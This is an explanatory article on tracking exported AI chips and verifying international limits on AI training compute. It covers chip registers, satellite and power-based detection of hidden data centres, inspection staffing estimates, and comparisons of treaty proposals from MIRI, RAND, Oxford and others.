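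Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the software. The estimate of less than $1 million is negligible next to the $111 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre computing in nine months of 2025. But it covers the firmware update, not the investigators who would have to follow up on tens of thousands of chips that didn't reply. Honest customers would also have to spend time explaining why their chips hadn't replied.

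Some sellers may accept this work if it helps them get export approval. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November export rules were already adding work for customers who had passed background checks. He worried that such rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get their GPUs.

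The objection about trust is harder to answer. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown capabilities in Nvidia's chips (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Days later, an American official confirmed that the government was exploring better location tracking through software or physical changes to chips (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025).

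Nvidia denied the charge that the H20 already had a backdoor, and the official's statement doesn't support it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites software experts interviewed by Reuters who said location checks needn't compromise a chip's security. A chip can prove its identity and answer a challenge without revealing its owner's data or letting anyone switch it off. Jacobs notes that Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a GPU.

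A clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill doesn't require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. This clause alone wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one, although the paper says that the bill prohibits backdoors and kill switches.

Foreign customers can read the code of Nvidia's monitoring program to see what data it collects, but they can't inspect the chip's firmware as easily. They also have to send the program's results to an American company.

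## How could governments monitor large chip stocks under an agreement?

Location checks track individual chips after export, but an international agreement to limit or supervise AI training would require governments to monitor whole stocks, including those of countries they distrust. Monitors would have to verify that declared chips are where their owners say they are, that no country has a large undeclared stock, and that owners use declared chips as the agreement allows.

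Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in a similar way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They point out that a country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. A perfect record of declared chips is of little use if the country can do the forbidden work in a hidden data centre.

### A register of declared chips

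*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early and detailed design. A group of governments would watch the production lines of the factories that can make advanced chips. There were fewer than two dozen such factories in 2023. The group would follow the chips through packaging and shipping, and if any disappeared, the last holder would be responsible for them. When a chip reached its buyer, the group would enter its serial number and owner in a directory. Owners would then report every resale or loss.

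Inspectors would check a random sample of the chips listed in the directory, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would look for signs of tampering and compare the serial number burned into each chip with the directory, so an owner couldn't present one chip as two.

The sample can be small. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300), whether the list has 100,000 entries or 10 million. But 1% of a large stock is a lot of compute. The table assumes a stock of a million H100s, with the missing ones running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

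| Missing chips | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Random checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 3,000 |
| 325 | 10^24 | 9,200 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^23 | 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if every missing chip is suspicious, but chips also break and clerks make mistakes. If honest errors affect 0.5% of entries, a sample of 300 will turn up an average of 1.5 missing chips without any cheating, compared with three if 1% are missing. Inspectors would need a larger sample to tell the two cases apart. Sampling from a directory also can't detect chips that were never listed in it.

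### Finding undeclared stocks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods by how much access the inspected country must give. Satellites need no access, so they are the natural starting point.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. The 10 MW limit comes from a single public test, in which an image classifier found every larger site in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

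The same power limit will also allow more compute as chips improve. For the same power, GB200 systems already do about 1.75 times as much computing as H100s. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. They recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because monitors may not find every worrying site.

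Electricity records can give inspectors a list of places to visit, provided the local utility cooperates, but power use alone doesn't show that a site holds AI chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

Supply-chain accounting compares the number of chips made with the number declared, so it works for sites of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently H100 equivalents) to named companies. They expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

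That limit is very loose. A cluster of a million H100e would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, and satellites would almost certainly detect it. The remainder is also smaller than the likely error in the total. Epoch AI's model undercounted Nvidia's shipments by 7% in H100e, and the same error in a total of 20.2 million would be 1.4 million. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' sales records could estimate the total much more accurately than outsiders.

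Governments could also learn of a secret project from the people working on it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such a project needs.

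Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitors using all methods together could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try to hide sites, they cannot rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would stay hidden, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At the usual 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than half of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

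### What declared chips are used for

The same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so counting chips doesn't show which one the owner is training. In Shavit's design, built-in software copies the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and stores a hash, a short code that only those exact weights would produce. The owner keeps a record of each training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip can demand the record of the run that produced it.

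Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take for a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That happens to match the total capacity in mid-2026. The calculation has three steps:

1. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would occupy about 1,270 of these chips at full speed.
2. To have a 90% chance of finding a chip with evidence of the run, inspectors must check about 19,000 random chips a month, or 232,000 a year.
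3. If one inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 inspectors.

The number of checks needed rises with the world's computing capacity and falls if inspectors only have to catch larger training runs. Catching runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors, and about 6,000 one year later if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimates of inspectors needed assume that every chip keeps the records required for these checks, which today's chips don't.

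The owner could still hand over a false record. To check it, inspectors can take two saved copies of the model, repeat the training that supposedly led from the first to the second, and compare the result with the second copy. They have to allow for small differences because large computations never repeat exactly. Checking 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 10^24 FLOP. To protect the developer's secrets, the test would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that is cut off from outside networks. Researchers have tried the method on a small scale, and others have found ways to fool it.

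Monitors could also attach devices to existing hardware. Power sensors would help show whether the chips did more work than the owner declared, and network taps would record samples of the data passing between servers. With these devices, monitors would not have to rely on a chip that the inspected country controls, but they would measure the chip's work less precisely.

A cruder option is to limit the speed of connections between racks. Each rack could still serve users, but training across many racks would be slow. At 25 gigabits per second, sending the weight changes of a trillion-parameter model would take almost 11 minutes, about 30 times as long as a whole training step of DeepSeek-V3. Training methods that exchange data less often would make this limit less effective.

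The most intrusive idea is a chip that stops or slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence. Nvidia has already used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. So chipmakers can restrict what a chip does, but it is much harder to design a restriction that a government's engineers can't bypass.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Security features that let a chip run only approved software | In use, but probably not secure against a state |
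| Signed records of a chip's work | Limited version exists; the full system is a design |
| Partial re-running of training | Research prototype |
| Power sensors | Sensors exist; the analysis is unfinished |
| Network taps | Design; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Slow links between racks | Equipment exists; verifying the limit is a design |
| Chips or servers that enforce licences | Design |

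Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, which they consider largely independent. Three are technical: features inside the chip, network taps and sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which rely on people. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 98% of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 88% of the time. Only those three could start soon, but they are probably less independent than the calculation assumes, because all three would be less likely to catch a violation by a small, loyal team.

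In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre to run the tests. This forecast is expert judgement, and nobody has tried such a system at scale. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of rule-enforcing hardware, about the launch price of 120 H100s.

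### The main proposals

Proposals disagree most about how large a training run to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. These four would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to running about 325 to 325,000 H100s for 90 days. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, set the lowest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) is among those with the highest.

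| Proposal | What it covers | From what size | Who inspects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Chip clusters, training runs and AI research | Over 16 H100e; approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Register within 120 days |
| Aguirre | Training and running of AI | Licences from 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | New agency modelled on the IAEA | Once chips can report their own use |
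| RAND paper | Large-scale training and use | Thousands of chips for months | Governments or a third party | Staff-based checks first, technical ones after more research |
| Oxford study | Data-centre computing | Small sites as well as large | Governments or an international body | About five years |

The RAND and Oxford papers describe ways to verify an agreement but don't propose a complete treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty based on audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models, security and management of developers above a compute threshold.

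MIRI's draft, the most specific, would have each country register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began.

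Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own that many and because 16 are too slow for a forbidden training run. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The draft's limit is far below what monitors can detect from outside. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could do 10^24 FLOP in three days. The draft therefore depends on sales records, domestic police work and whistleblowers. It predicts that enforcement at this size will be challenging and suggests an alternative that starts with sites above 100,000 H100e within 10 days, then moves to those above 10,000 in the following 30. RAND's scope of thousands of chips is closer to what monitors could check, but it would leave many smaller clusters unsupervised.

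### Objections and replies

Inspections could expose trade and military secrets. Supporters of inspections answer that a trusted cluster can release only a pass or fail result, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That precedent is good evidence that rivals will share the locations of important sites, but weaker evidence that they would let each other test their AI models. The technology that would protect those models also isn't secure enough yet.

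Monitoring could also give governments dangerous power over computing. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large clusters and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of their draft agreement.

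Chips already sold are a harder problem. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer ones replaced them, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Even a small share of current stocks would provide a lot of computing power. If a new register missed 1% of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, the missing 310,000 H100e could together do almost 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, though they would have to be in one place or well connected to do it in a single run. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips that smugglers have diverted to China is already twice that 1%.

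The cost of monitoring depends on the method. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors to existing servers would avoid that expense, though precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but could let more undeclared work go undetected.

Better algorithms may be the most serious long-term difficulty. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then two years from now a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model that would take 90,000 today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the relevant amount of compute shrinks, efforts to find hidden sites will fail before other parts of the monitoring system. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research too, which would mean monitoring thousands or tens of thousands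 of researchers. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring can't hold back a given ability forever. They see it as a way to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before others catch up.

### Where the United States, China and Britain stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement obliges any of the three countries to declare its chip stock or admit inspectors. The United States uses export licences and monthly sales reports to track chips abroad, and the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, has the same purpose. None of these measures would let another country monitor the chips in American data centres.

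In its 2025 complaint to Nvidia, China publicly objected to tracking and shutdown features in American chips. It is unclear from that complaint whether China would accept devices that both sides had designed and inspected.

Britain's AI Security Institute took part in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used chip security features to test a model confidentially. Such a test could help verify what a declared model can do, but not how many chips a country has. Advocates, including the newsletter writer tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, want the government to go further.
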